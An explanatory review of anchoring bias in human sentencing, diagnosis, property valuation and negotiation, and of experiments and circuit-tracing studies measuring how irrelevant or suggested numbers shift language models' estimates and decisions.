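# Anchoring in language model decisions about sentences, diagnoses, prices and negotiations

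## What anchoring is and how it affects human judges, doctors and buyers

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment toward a number or suggestion presented beforehand (the anchor) by more than the anchor's information justifies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Researchers have since looked for it in judges setting prison terms, emergency doctors, property valuers and people haggling over a price. More recently, they have looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now also ask these systems what sentence fits a crime, what disease a patient has, what a flat is worth and how to answer the other side's offer.

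In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. They first asked whether the percentage of African countries among United Nations members was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for the percentage itself (recounted in *Blind or Biased?*, Englich's 2006 review of anchoring in courtrooms). People who had spun 10 answered 25 percent on average, and people who had spun 65 answered 45 percent (repeated in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026).

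In another of their experiments, the anchor came from the problem itself. One group estimated the product 1×2×…×8 and another estimated 8×7×…×1. The median answers were 512 and 2,250, respectively. The group that saw the small numbers first gave lower estimates, though both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

A number from a wheel of fortune is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the right answer. Most anchors outside the laboratory are informative. For example, a prosecutor has read the file before demanding a sentence, and an asking price usually reflects something about the flat. Some movement toward an informative anchor is sensible, and only the excess counts as anchoring. Psychologists often use wheels and dice because all movement toward an irrelevant anchor is excess.

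An anchor reaches a language model through the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses all of them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. So when a model answers "eight months", the calculation has included the facts of the case, the statute, the prosecutor's demand and any irrelevant number in the prompt. An instruction to ignore the irrelevant number is only another input to the same calculation. Training may leave a model that gives such a number almost no weight, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this. The model's own earlier words are also inputs, so a figure near the start of a long answer can act as an anchor for the rest of it.

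### The anchoring index and the dice experiment

Percentages, months in prison and Polish zlotys need a common measure. The usual one is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean judgment after the high anchor − mean judgment after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means people on average adopted the anchor as their answer. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

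The most cited legal experiment on anchoring comes from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006). The participants were junior lawyers in Germany with some initial practical experience of criminal courts. They read a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, and the relevant passages of the penal code. Each lawyer then rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand, in months on probation, and wrote the number in the questionnaire. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. The lawyers said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then gave their own sentence as if they were the judge.

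After a throw of 3 the mean sentence was 5.28 months, and after a 9 it was 7.81 months. The index is therefore (7.81 − 5.28) ÷ (9 − 3) = 2.53 ÷ 6, or about 0.42, which means the difference in months was about two fifths of the difference between the throws. When the experimenters asked, 79 percent of the lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision. Because the question came after sentencing, Englich suspects that some of the other 21 percent had noticed the number's influence on them. Researchers have since repeated the dice experiment on a language model.

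The same paper contains three other studies. In one, the number came from a journalist, who asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years. In another, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years in the profession read a demand of three or nine months and a clear statement that the number was random. They too gave higher sentences after the higher number. Experience did not shrink the effect in any of this work, though according to Englich the experienced judges were more confident in their equally biased judgments. The remaining study examined the cause of the effect.

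### Two accounts of the pull

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move toward a better answer and stop too soon, typically at the first value that seems acceptable. For example, a lawyer who would accept any sentence from five to eight months would stop at eight when adjusting down from nine, and at five when adjusting up from three. Englich points out that this doesn't explain why plausible anchors also influence people, since an anchor already inside the acceptable range gives them no reason to adjust.

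The rival account, selective accessibility, is that people selectively recall evidence that fits the anchor. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, by Strack and Mussweiler, is an early statement of it. To decide whether a sentence should be above or below five years, a judge first considers whether five years could be right. This brings to mind facts that would support five years, such as the defendant's use of force, and the judge still has those facts in mind when choosing a figure. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested the idea by having legal professionals throw dice, sort words into incriminating and exculpatory ones, and then choose a sentence. Those who had thrown the high number sorted the incriminating words much faster than those who had thrown the low one.

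Neither account has done well in later tests. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and found no evidence for the theory's mechanism in any of them. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor, as the older account requires. Other possible explanations are that people take the anchor as a hint from whoever supplied it, or that the anchor changes how they use the answer scale without changing their beliefs about the case.

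The anchoring effect is much better established than its explanations. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) notes that when a large collaboration repeated classic psychology experiments in 2014, basic anchoring was two to three times as strong as in the originals.

### Judges and juries

Judges can give very different sentences for the same case, which leaves room for an irrelevant number to influence them. In the German experiments, judges' decisions on the same shoplifting file ranged from acquittal to fifteen months, and their decisions on the same rape file ranged from acquittal to five and a half years.

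Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, gave hypothetical cases to more than six hundred trial judges in three countries. The judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They awarded more compensation after learning of a legal cap on damages, although legislators introduce caps to hold awards down. The order in which they saw criminal cases affected their sentences, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a television court show also affected their judgments. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, found that even a street address, which nobody could defend as a basis for a decision, influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges from numerous jurisdictions.

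*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pools 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measures the size of the effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Studies with a control group that saw no anchor gave d = 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73), and studies without such a group gave 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). The second figure is probably larger because those studies compared a high anchor with a low one, which shift judgments in opposite directions, so the difference includes both shifts.

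There were signs of publication bias. Studies that found no effect may not have been published, so the true averages could be lower. In passages reproduced by Palo Alto University, the meta-analysts say more studies are needed before anyone calls legal anchoring robust.

Some anchoring findings have been called into question, mostly those where the anchor is weak or irrelevant to the case. Imhoff and Nickolaus report that a 2015 experiment, which Englich herself co-authored, found anchoring on a relevant sentencing demand but none on a clearly irrelevant one. They also cite an earlier result of hers in which the effect could disappear when participants did not have to say whether the anchor was too high or too low. This matters because judges in real courts are not asked to compare the right sentence with an irrelevant number, such as one shouted by a heckler.

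*Subliminal anchoring* (Mussweiler and Englich, 2005) reported an effect from numbers flashed too fast to notice. Röseler and colleagues (2021) ran two close replications with large samples and found no sign of it. The claim in *Incidental environmental anchors* that numbers in the surroundings shift people's sales estimates has also failed to replicate twice, and one of those replications found d = 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original. A street address seems to be this kind of number, so the 2026 result with judges is surprising and worth repeating. No failed direct replication of the dice experiment seems to be on record.

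Real judges hear a number from each side, and in Germany the prosecution speaks first. Englich and colleagues argued that this order harms the defendant twice, because the prosecutor's demand influences both the judge and the defence lawyer. In their rape case, the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months. The higher demand raised both the judges' sentences and the sentences that defence lawyers recommended, although none of the lawyers reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. In follow-up experiments, judges gave lower sentences when the defence's number came first, and Englich concluded that speaking last may be a disadvantage.

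Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the effect of order in a larger study and registered their predictions in advance. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with closing speeches from the prosecution and defence, varied the sentence each side demanded, and reversed the order of the speeches for half of the students. They did not ask the students to compare anything with an anchor.

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
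|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the demands made no difference to the sentence, but their size did. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand went with about 0.29 of a month more in the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand with about 0.37. The students could turn back to the first demand, which might have weakened an effect of order, but judges also have both demands in their notes. A better objection is that the experimenters fixed the defence's demand, so the design cannot show whether a harsh demand from the prosecutor frightens the defence into asking for more.

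When the prosecution went first, the standard deviation of the sentences students gave was 14 months if the two demands were 30 months apart and 31 months if they were 126 months apart. If every student had started from the midpoint, a wider gap should not have increased the spread this much. Imhoff and Nickolaus think some students anchored on the higher demand and others on the lower one. An anchoring index of 0.4 for a group may therefore describe hardly anybody in it.

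Juries are the main counterexample. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) had rare access to the deliberations of real jurors, in 31 cases with 33 plaintiffs in which the jury awarded damages. Jurors often thought the amount the plaintiff's lawyer requested was irrelevant or even outrageous. They reacted worst to requests for pain and suffering, which have no bills to check, and these requests influenced them less than those based on firmer evidence.

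It is unclear how reassuring this is, because most of the lawyers in the dice experiment also dismissed the number and it still influenced them. However, Diamond and colleagues did find that the jurors' disapproval was reflected in the verdicts, and these jurors were debating a real plaintiff's money, which laboratory experiments can't reproduce. Each trial has only one set of requests, so we can't know what the same jury would have awarded if the plaintiff had asked for less. In some experiments on absurdly high claims, awards fell because the plaintiff lost credibility, while in others they still rose. The meta-analysts interpret this to mean that an absurd demand loses some of its effect but still raises awards.

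### Doctors

In medicine, the anchor is usually a word. *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) uses the reason for the visit that emergency departments record before the doctor sees the patient. According to UCLA Health, the data covered 108,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018, all of whom had congestive heart failure and came in short of breath. The recorded reason mentioned heart failure for some patients and something broader, such as "shortness of breath", for others.

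Heart failure and pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung, both cause breathlessness. According to Medical Xpress (2023), doctors were a third less likely to test for a clot when the patient's note mentioned heart failure, and when they did test, they tended to do it later. Yet patients had clots at the same rate within 30 days whether or not their notes mentioned heart failure.

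That last number is important to the argument because nobody assigned the notes at random. A nurse may write "heart failure" because the patient looks like a typical case of it. If such patients had fewer clots, testing them less would be good medicine. The equal rates suggest that they had just as many, and that the clots were found later.

"Anchoring" may not be quite the right word for the emergency-room finding. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) uses the term only for the weight that a first impression gets at the outset. It treats a changed search for evidence as confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or weighing evidence to support a view already held. By that definition, the finding is at least partly confirmation bias, because a doctor who orders fewer tests has changed the search. Researchers cannot separate the two using hospital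 records.

### Valuers, buyers and negotiators

Kazak and colleagues tested 170 Polish property professionals: valuers, brokers, managers and academics. They first asked five experts to value a flat from a short description with no price in it. The experts' valuations averaged 217,000 zlotys, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The professionals then read the same description with a proposed price added at the end, either 139,000 or 295,000 zlotys. These anchors were six standard deviations below and above the experts' average. The 90 people who saw the low price valued the flat at 195,882 zlotys on average, and the 80 who saw the high one valued it at 267,508. Dividing the difference of 71,626 by the 156,000 gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.46.

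The high anchor had a larger effect than the low one. Both were 78,000 away from the experts' figure of 217,000, but the average was about 21,000 below that figure with the low anchor and about 50,000 above it with the high anchor. The baseline comes from only five experts, so the asymmetry may not mean much, but Kazak and colleagues point out that valuations can't fall below zero and have no upper limit.

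They also report that experience and education made no difference, but their test could easily miss a real benefit of experience. They correlated experience with the signed error of each valuation, across both groups together. If experience helped people resist the anchors, it would reduce upward errors in one group and downward errors in the other, and these effects would largely cancel out in the correlation.

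The evidence for anchoring is more mixed for ordinary buyers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that a random number shifted what people were willing to pay for common goods. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, notes that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment with the same manipulation and found very weak anchoring for such goods and none for simple lotteries.

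Anchoring effects appear larger in negotiation. A 2006 meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie, which Bystranowski and colleagues cite as the most similar to their own, found an average correlation of 0.5 between the anchor and the outcome of simulated negotiations. The correlation was smaller among professional negotiators and when other figures were available, though neither difference was statistically significant. Unlike a random number, a first offer gives the other side information about what the bidder hopes for, and perhaps about the bidder's reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. Some of the correlation therefore comes from people drawing a fair inference from the offer.

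## When moving toward a suggested number is a mistake

An appraiser values a flat at 300,000 and then learns that the seller is asking 360,000. The appraiser has some reason to reconsider, because the seller may know things about the flat that the appraiser missed. Only a rise beyond what the asking price justifies counts as anchoring, so a shift by an appraiser or a language model is little evidence of anchoring until we know how large it should have been.

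### How much weight a number deserves

Statisticians combine two uncertain estimates of the same quantity by weighting each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the appraiser's own estimate has a standard deviation of 30,000, and the asking price, taken as a signal of the flat's value, has a standard deviation of 60,000. Then:

weight of the asking price = (1 ÷ 60,000²) ÷ (1 ÷ 30,000² + 1 ÷ 60,000²) = 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2

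revised estimate = 0.8 × 300,000 + 0.2 × 360,000 = 312,000

The revised estimate has a standard deviation of about 26,800, so an appraiser who ignored the price would be ignoring useful information. An appraiser who answered 330,000 would be giving the price a weight of 0.5. Of the 30,000 shift from the original estimate, 12,000 is justified and 18,000 is anchoring. The sum of two dice has no connection to the flat, so its precision as a signal is zero. It should get a weight of 0, which leaves the estimate at 300,000.

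These weights are on the same scale as the anchoring index. If the asking price were 240,000 instead of 360,000, the same calculation would give 288,000 instead of 312,000, so the index is (312,000 − 288,000) ÷ (360,000 − 240,000) = 0.2. An index of 0.2 is therefore correct for this appraiser, and an index of 0 is too low. The error is the difference between the index and the justified weight.

The calculation assumes that asking prices are right on average, but sellers often ask for more than they expect to get. If the usual markup is 20,000, the appraiser should treat the asking price as a signal of 340,000 and settle on 308,000. The calculation also assumes that the errors in the asking price and the appraiser's estimate are independent. If the seller's agent looked at the same recent sales as the appraiser, the price adds less information, and with these standard deviations a correlation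 of 0.5 between the errors reduces its weight to 0. Finally, the formula gives the price the same weight however far it is from the appraiser's estimate, even though an asking price of 3,600,000 is probably a typing error.

Finally, the appraiser must know both standard deviations and must have estimated 300,000 before seeing the price. A language model normally has no earlier estimate, because the number is already in its prompt. Researchers have to get one by running the model separately without the number.

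In the Polish experiment with property professionals, the five experts' valuations had a standard deviation of 13,000. If we take that as one valuer's uncertainty, the index of 0.46 is right only if the proposed price has a standard deviation of about 14,000, which would make it nearly as accurate as a professional valuation. But the proposed prices were 78,000 away from the experts' average. Most of the professionals' shift toward those prices therefore looks like error, though the spread among five experts may understate how unsure each of them was.

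### The same number with and without a source

Researchers rarely have the figures for such a calculation. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, avoids the need for them by giving models the same number under two descriptions. The main test has 50 factual questions with numerical answers, and the anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one version of the prompt, the number is described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and the model has to say whether the true value is higher or lower. In another, the same number is attributed to a "reliable reference source". A third version contains no number. Each prompt is a separate call to the model, so nothing carries over between versions.

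Jhang computes the anchoring index on natural logarithms (ln), separately for each question and each description:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

source selectivity = index for the reliable source − index for the random number

With logarithms, a 10 percent error counts the same for the height of a building as for the length of a river. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that answers 110 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one has an index of about 0.25.

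Models differed widely in how much they moved toward random numbers. When Jhang asked for a single answer, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, had a mean index of about 0.946, close to copying the number. OpenAI's larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had a mean index of 0.039. The indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. Asking for several estimates instead of one lowered the index for Qwen3-8B and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang had registered the predictions in advance and set 0.10 as the smallest index that would matter. Jhang found no reliable pull from random numbers in Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, but doesn't treat this as proof that there is none.

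Source selectivity is easy to misread without the two indices it is calculated from. In the flat example, the right weights are 0.2 for the asking price and 0 for the dice, so the right selectivity is 0.2. A model with indices of 0.5 and 0.3 has the same selectivity but gives both numbers far too much weight. A selectivity near 0 can mean that the model ignores both numbers or that it adopts both. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers was 0.946, so its selectivity would have been only 0.054 even if it had fully adopted the reliable source's number.

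Another problem is that the reliable source is always wrong by a factor of 1.5. Jhang points out that a model that can recall the true value may reasonably ignore the source. In trial runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already recall too many of the answers, so Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for them. Factual questions are becoming a poor test of anchoring in strong models, because these models have little uncertainty about the answers for an anchor to influence.

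Another of Jhang's experiments applies the same idea to 32 everyday decisions, each with two options. The models estimate the probability that one option is better for the person concerned. In some prompts, they are told that this option was randomly made the status quo or the preselected default. In others, they are told that an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances recommends it. The advice moved the probabilities by more than 5 percentage points in all six model set-ups. The random labels had no confirmed effect in any of them, and several of the average effects were small. The models therefore treated a recommendation with a reason behind it differently from an arbitrary label, as they should.

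The closest precedent for Jhang's work is *AnchorBench*, a benchmark that Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented in 2026. It also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and it varies how the anchor enters the prompt.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used two older designs from psychology, which differ in a way that bears on whether moving toward the number is a mistake. In the first, the model says whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number (are there more or fewer than 2,500 fjords in Norway?) and then estimates the quantity. In the second, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Huang and colleagues usually collected 100 answers per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was both statistically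 significant and large. Large meant an index above 0.4 in the first design, or an average change of more than 20 percent in the second.

| Model | Index, higher-or-lower question | Questions anchored, higher-or-lower | Questions anchored, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
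| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning on) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

In the smallest model here, the slot machine affected more questions than the higher-or-lower comparison did. In the larger models, the slot machine lost most of its effect, while the comparison kept much of its own. Some of the comparison's remaining effect may be sensible, because nothing in the prompt indicates that 2,500 is random, and a person who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords has probably chosen a number in the right range. The indices in the second column therefore mix error with reasonable inference. Jhang's random-number wording avoids this problem.

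The last two columns are only roughly comparable because they use different measures. Both measures also ignore direction, so a question can count as anchored even if the model's answer moved away from the suggested number. This probably inflates the figures for the smallest models, whose answers are the most erratic.

### Known facts, invented quantities and confidence

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B about general-knowledge quantities and about invented commodities, which have no true value to recall. For the general-knowledge quantities, the median anchoring index was 0 under all six wordings of the prompt. For the invented commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model gave roughly the anchor as its answer. Bose puts the human figure at about 0.49.

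In experiments like this, the model may be reproducing the expected result because it was trained on text about Tversky and Kahneman. Bose tested for this by telling the model, in half of the wordings, that it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias. When the prompt gave the model no particular personality, this label made little difference on invented quantities, where the index went from 0.95 without it to 1.01 with it. The label had a large effect in Bose's version of the Asch conformity experiment, where a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer. The same model followed the group in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. Anchoring in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on recognising the experiment.

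An index near 1 may not be an error, because precision weighting gives the same extremes. A model that is certain of a fact has an estimate with a standard deviation near 0, so it should give an outside number no weight. A model with no idea has a very large standard deviation, so it should give even a poor signal a weight close to 1. Bose accepts this reading as equally good, since the anchor was the only information in the prompt about the invented quantity. The model didn't show the human middle ground, where people partly know the answer and partly rely on the anchor. But Bose had no questions of intermediate difficulty, so we can't tell whether the model would have shown it.

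The median also does not reflect the 3 to 4 percent of invented items on which the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

Jhang changed the source of the number but asked about real facts, while Bose changed what the model could know but did not compare a random source with a reliable one. A useful next experiment would be to ask about an invented quantity and state that the number came from a random-number generator. The model should then give the number no weight, however little it knows, so an index near 1 would plainly be an error. The 0.039 that Jhang found for gpt-oss-120b doesn't predict the outcome, because it comes from facts the model may well have known.

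The closest evidence so far comes from *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), in which Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), a later paper on the internal mechanism, summarises the finding. Confidence here means how strongly the model favours its current answer over the alternatives. If one model puts 95 percent of its probability on a wrong answer, and another puts 30 percent on the right answer and spreads the rest across other answers, an irrelevant number should move the second model more.

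An appraiser with a vague estimate should be more open to an asking price, because the price can be informative. Moving toward a randomly generated number is a mistake, however uncertain the appraiser is. Yet irrelevant numbers also seem to have more influence as uncertainty grows.

### Tracing the anchor inside the model

The studies discussed so far compare final answers. A few others look at what happens between the prompt and the answer, and they differ in what they change.

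*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also changes only the prompt, but it measures probabilities instead of sampled answers. It tests six small, older open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, on questions about percentages of United Nations members, modeled on the original wheel of fortune experiment. For each prompt, it computes the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and takes the average weighted by those probabilities, which can detect a shift too small to change the most likely answer. Higher anchors mostly raised the average. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median difference across the models was 7.17 percentage points, or about 0.13 of the gap between the anchors, compared with 0.36 in the original human experiment. This comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question and the models' figure from five others.

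Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributes to the probability of each answer. The results did not always match the shifts in the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the average answer while the anchor's measured contribution fell. This can happen because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers. An anchor that made every percentage equally more likely would raise the contribution without moving the estimate. The measure shows that the anchor affects the probabilities, but it doesn't reliably show which way the anchor moves the estimate. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the internal mechanism.

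Activation patching changes a model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes, layer by layer, between prompt and answer. A researcher records the activations on a normal input, runs the model again on a corrupted input, and restores the recorded activations at one point in the network. If the original answer returns, that point carries information the answer depends on.

Huang and colleagues restored activations at individual words in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the higher-or-lower design, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the early layers, before the middle of the network, and were not clearly more important than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and suggest that reasoning can dilute it. However, they did this patching in only one model, on ten questions they had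 already classified as anchored.

Owusu and colleagues did the most detailed tracing, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They made 100 factual estimation questions multiple-choice, with nine options that included the right answer and both anchors. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens and was otherwise identical.

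All four models shifted toward the anchors. The options run roughly from the low anchor to the high one, so dividing the gap between the two average shifts by that range approximates an anchoring index. The index was about 0.25 for Qwen and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version, but only 0.08 and 0.09 for the two versions of Llama. Instruction tuning didn't reduce anchoring in either family.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues measured the model's raw score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matches the anchor. The anchored prompt reduced this difference in every model. They then estimated how much each component of the network, and each connection between components, contributes to the reduction. Swapping every connection separately would take too long, so they used a mathematical approximation to rank the connections.

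The researchers then tested the ranking by actually swapping activations. They ran the control prompt, left the top-ranked connections alone, and overwrote everything else with activations from the anchored run. If the score difference stays near its control value, those connections account for most of the anchor's effect. They repeated this for sets of different sizes and summarised recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the equivalent method for whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Some advantage is unsurprising because connections are a finer unit, but the gap suggests there is no small "anchoring module" to remove.

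High and low anchors mostly use the same pathways. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of connections for each, about two thirds were the same, and pathways found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Pathways carried over less reliably between a model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections from the original Qwen model recovered 92 percent of the effect in that model, while the top 5 percent from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 percent. A repair that works on one version of a model may therefore fail after further training.

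The tracing also qualifies the claim that anchoring is shallow. In Llama, the important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues also found in that model family. In Qwen, they were in the middle and later layers.

The multiple-choice format is the main reason for caution. The instruction-tuned Qwen model shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66 percent of the questions when it had nine options, but on only 2 percent when it had two. A model that writes out its own number, perhaps after several paragraphs of reasoning, may also behave differently.

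In their tracing experiments, Owusu and colleagues used only irrelevant numbers, so we don't know whether the model processes relevant ones, such as an asking price or a colleague's estimate, through the same connections. If it does, blocking those connections would also stop the model from using good information, and it would be better to make the model check where a number came from.

### Where the pull should be strongest

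None of these experiments used a sentencing, clinical or bargaining task, but their results suggest that in such tasks anchors should pull hardest where the model has no firm answer of its own. Sentencing is an obvious case, because the penal code gives a range and there is no correct number of months for a model to recall. The value of a particular flat is similar, since comparable sales narrow it down but don't settle it. In diagnosis, the pull is probably weak in textbook cases and stronger when the symptoms fit several diseases.

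If this is right, the near-zero anchoring indices of strong models on factual questions give a court little reason to expect those models to resist anchors in sentencing. They may resist the anchor on a factual question because they know the answer, but a model can't determine the right prison sentence just by knowing more facts.

However, a strong pull in these tasks would not always be a mistake, because an informative anchor also deserves more weight when the decision-maker is less certain. Suppose a prosecutor's demand is a signal of the right sentence with a standard deviation of six months. A judge whose own estimate has a standard deviation of two months should give the demand a weight of 0.1, and one whose estimate has a standard deviation of six months should give it 0.5. Both should give a weight of 0 to a number rolled on dice, which carries no information about the right sentence.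 For the prosecutor's demand, an index of 0.4 would be far too high for the first judge and slightly too low for the second. The same difficulty arises with first offers in bargaining.

The prediction could also fail because a model can be confident even when there is no correct answer to recall. It might have picked up a habitual sentence for shoplifting that it gives almost every time. On Owusu and Feldman's evidence, such a model would resist an anchor even though nothing justifies its confidence. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same case many times without any number and recording how much its answers vary. The cases with the most varied answers should then show the largest shifts when an irrelevant number is added. If the shifts are just as large in cases where the model always gives the same answer, confidence does not protect it from anchoring.

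## Legal cases with an irrelevant detail changed

Anchors should strongly affect models' sentencing decisions, because no model can recall the correct number of months for a particular theft. The most direct test so far adapted the dice experiment for a language model and found a much weaker effect than the original did in German lawyers.

### The dice experiment on a decision model

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe. Jev reads a written case and returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than generating text, so that other software can use the output directly. Each prompt began with "Two dice were tossed, and their sum was" and a number from 2 to 12, followed by the same shoplifting case. Jev then assigned probabilities to sentences from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for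 each sum.

They turned each response into an implied sentence by multiplying every sentence on the scale by its probability and adding the results. If Jev gave 6 and 7 months a probability of one half each, the implied sentence would be 6.5 months. The mean was 6.248 months after a sum of 3 and 6.550 months after a sum of 9:

anchoring index = (6.550 − 6.248) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.302 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05

The same two numbers moved the German lawyers by 2.53 months, about eight times as far, for an index of 0.42.

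Jev's shift is small but isn't noise, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.287 to 0.318 months. That interval only measures how much Jev's answers vary across repeated runs of the same case, so a different shoplifting case might give a larger or smaller shift.

The lawyers also faced a stronger anchor, since they had to treat the number as the prosecutor's demand and compare it with the right sentence. Jev's prompt contained a remark about dice unrelated to the case. Anchoring on clearly irrelevant numbers has sometimes disappeared when people weren't asked to make such a comparison, so the number might have affected the lawyers' sentences less too if they had read Jev's prompt.

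The answer scale of 3 to 9 months makes the result harder still to interpret. It left room for a large effect, because a model that gave the dice number as its sentence would have moved from 3 months to 9. But it excluded acquittal and sentences above 9 months, both of which German judges have chosen for a similar case file. It also pulls uncertain answers toward the middle. A model that spreads its probability evenly from 3 to 9 months has an implied sentence of exactly 6, whatever it has read. The scale suggests that the right sentence lies between 3 and 9 months, which may have influenced Jev more than the dice did. Repeating the test with a scale from 1 to 24 months would show whether it did.

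Jev's answers were vague. Its confidence score is based on the average distance between its probabilities and the most likely answer. The score is 100 percent if a single answer has all the probability, and 0 if the spread is at least as wide as an even distribution around the middle of the scale. Mean confidence peaked at 17.6 percent for a sum of 7 and fell to 0.8 percent for a sum of 12. An irrelevant number should move a model most when it has no firm answer, but Jev moved very little. This counts against the prediction, at least for this model and this weak anchor.

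Confidence was low at 12, but the large number can't only have flattened the distribution, because that would have lowered the implied sentence toward 6, and it rose to 6.811. Perhaps each number shifts a little probability toward its own end of the scale. A 7 would then fall near Jev's usual answer and concentrate probability there, while a 12 would move some probability up toward 9 months and leave the rest where it was.

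The low sums don't fit a simple account in which smaller numbers lead to shorter sentences. A sum of 2 gave a mean of 6.338 months, more than a sum of 3, and the mean fell again at 4 before it began to rise. Imperatrice and colleagues offer no explanation. They also didn't test a version without dice, so we can't tell whether a sum of 3 lowered Jev's sentence or a sum of 9 raised it. TypeSafe warns in its documentation against treating scores that fall between points on the scale as exact, which is another reason not to make much of differences of hundredths of a month.

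A chatbot would answer the same question with a single figure, perhaps after several paragraphs of reasoning. A shift of 0.3 months in an average of probabilities might never change that figure. But a chatbot's early sentences become inputs to its later ones, so a small initial shift could grow. We can't tell from Jev's result which would happen. Even small shifts can matter for software that acts on probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80 percent. A fall from 83 to 77 percent would send the customer to a human.

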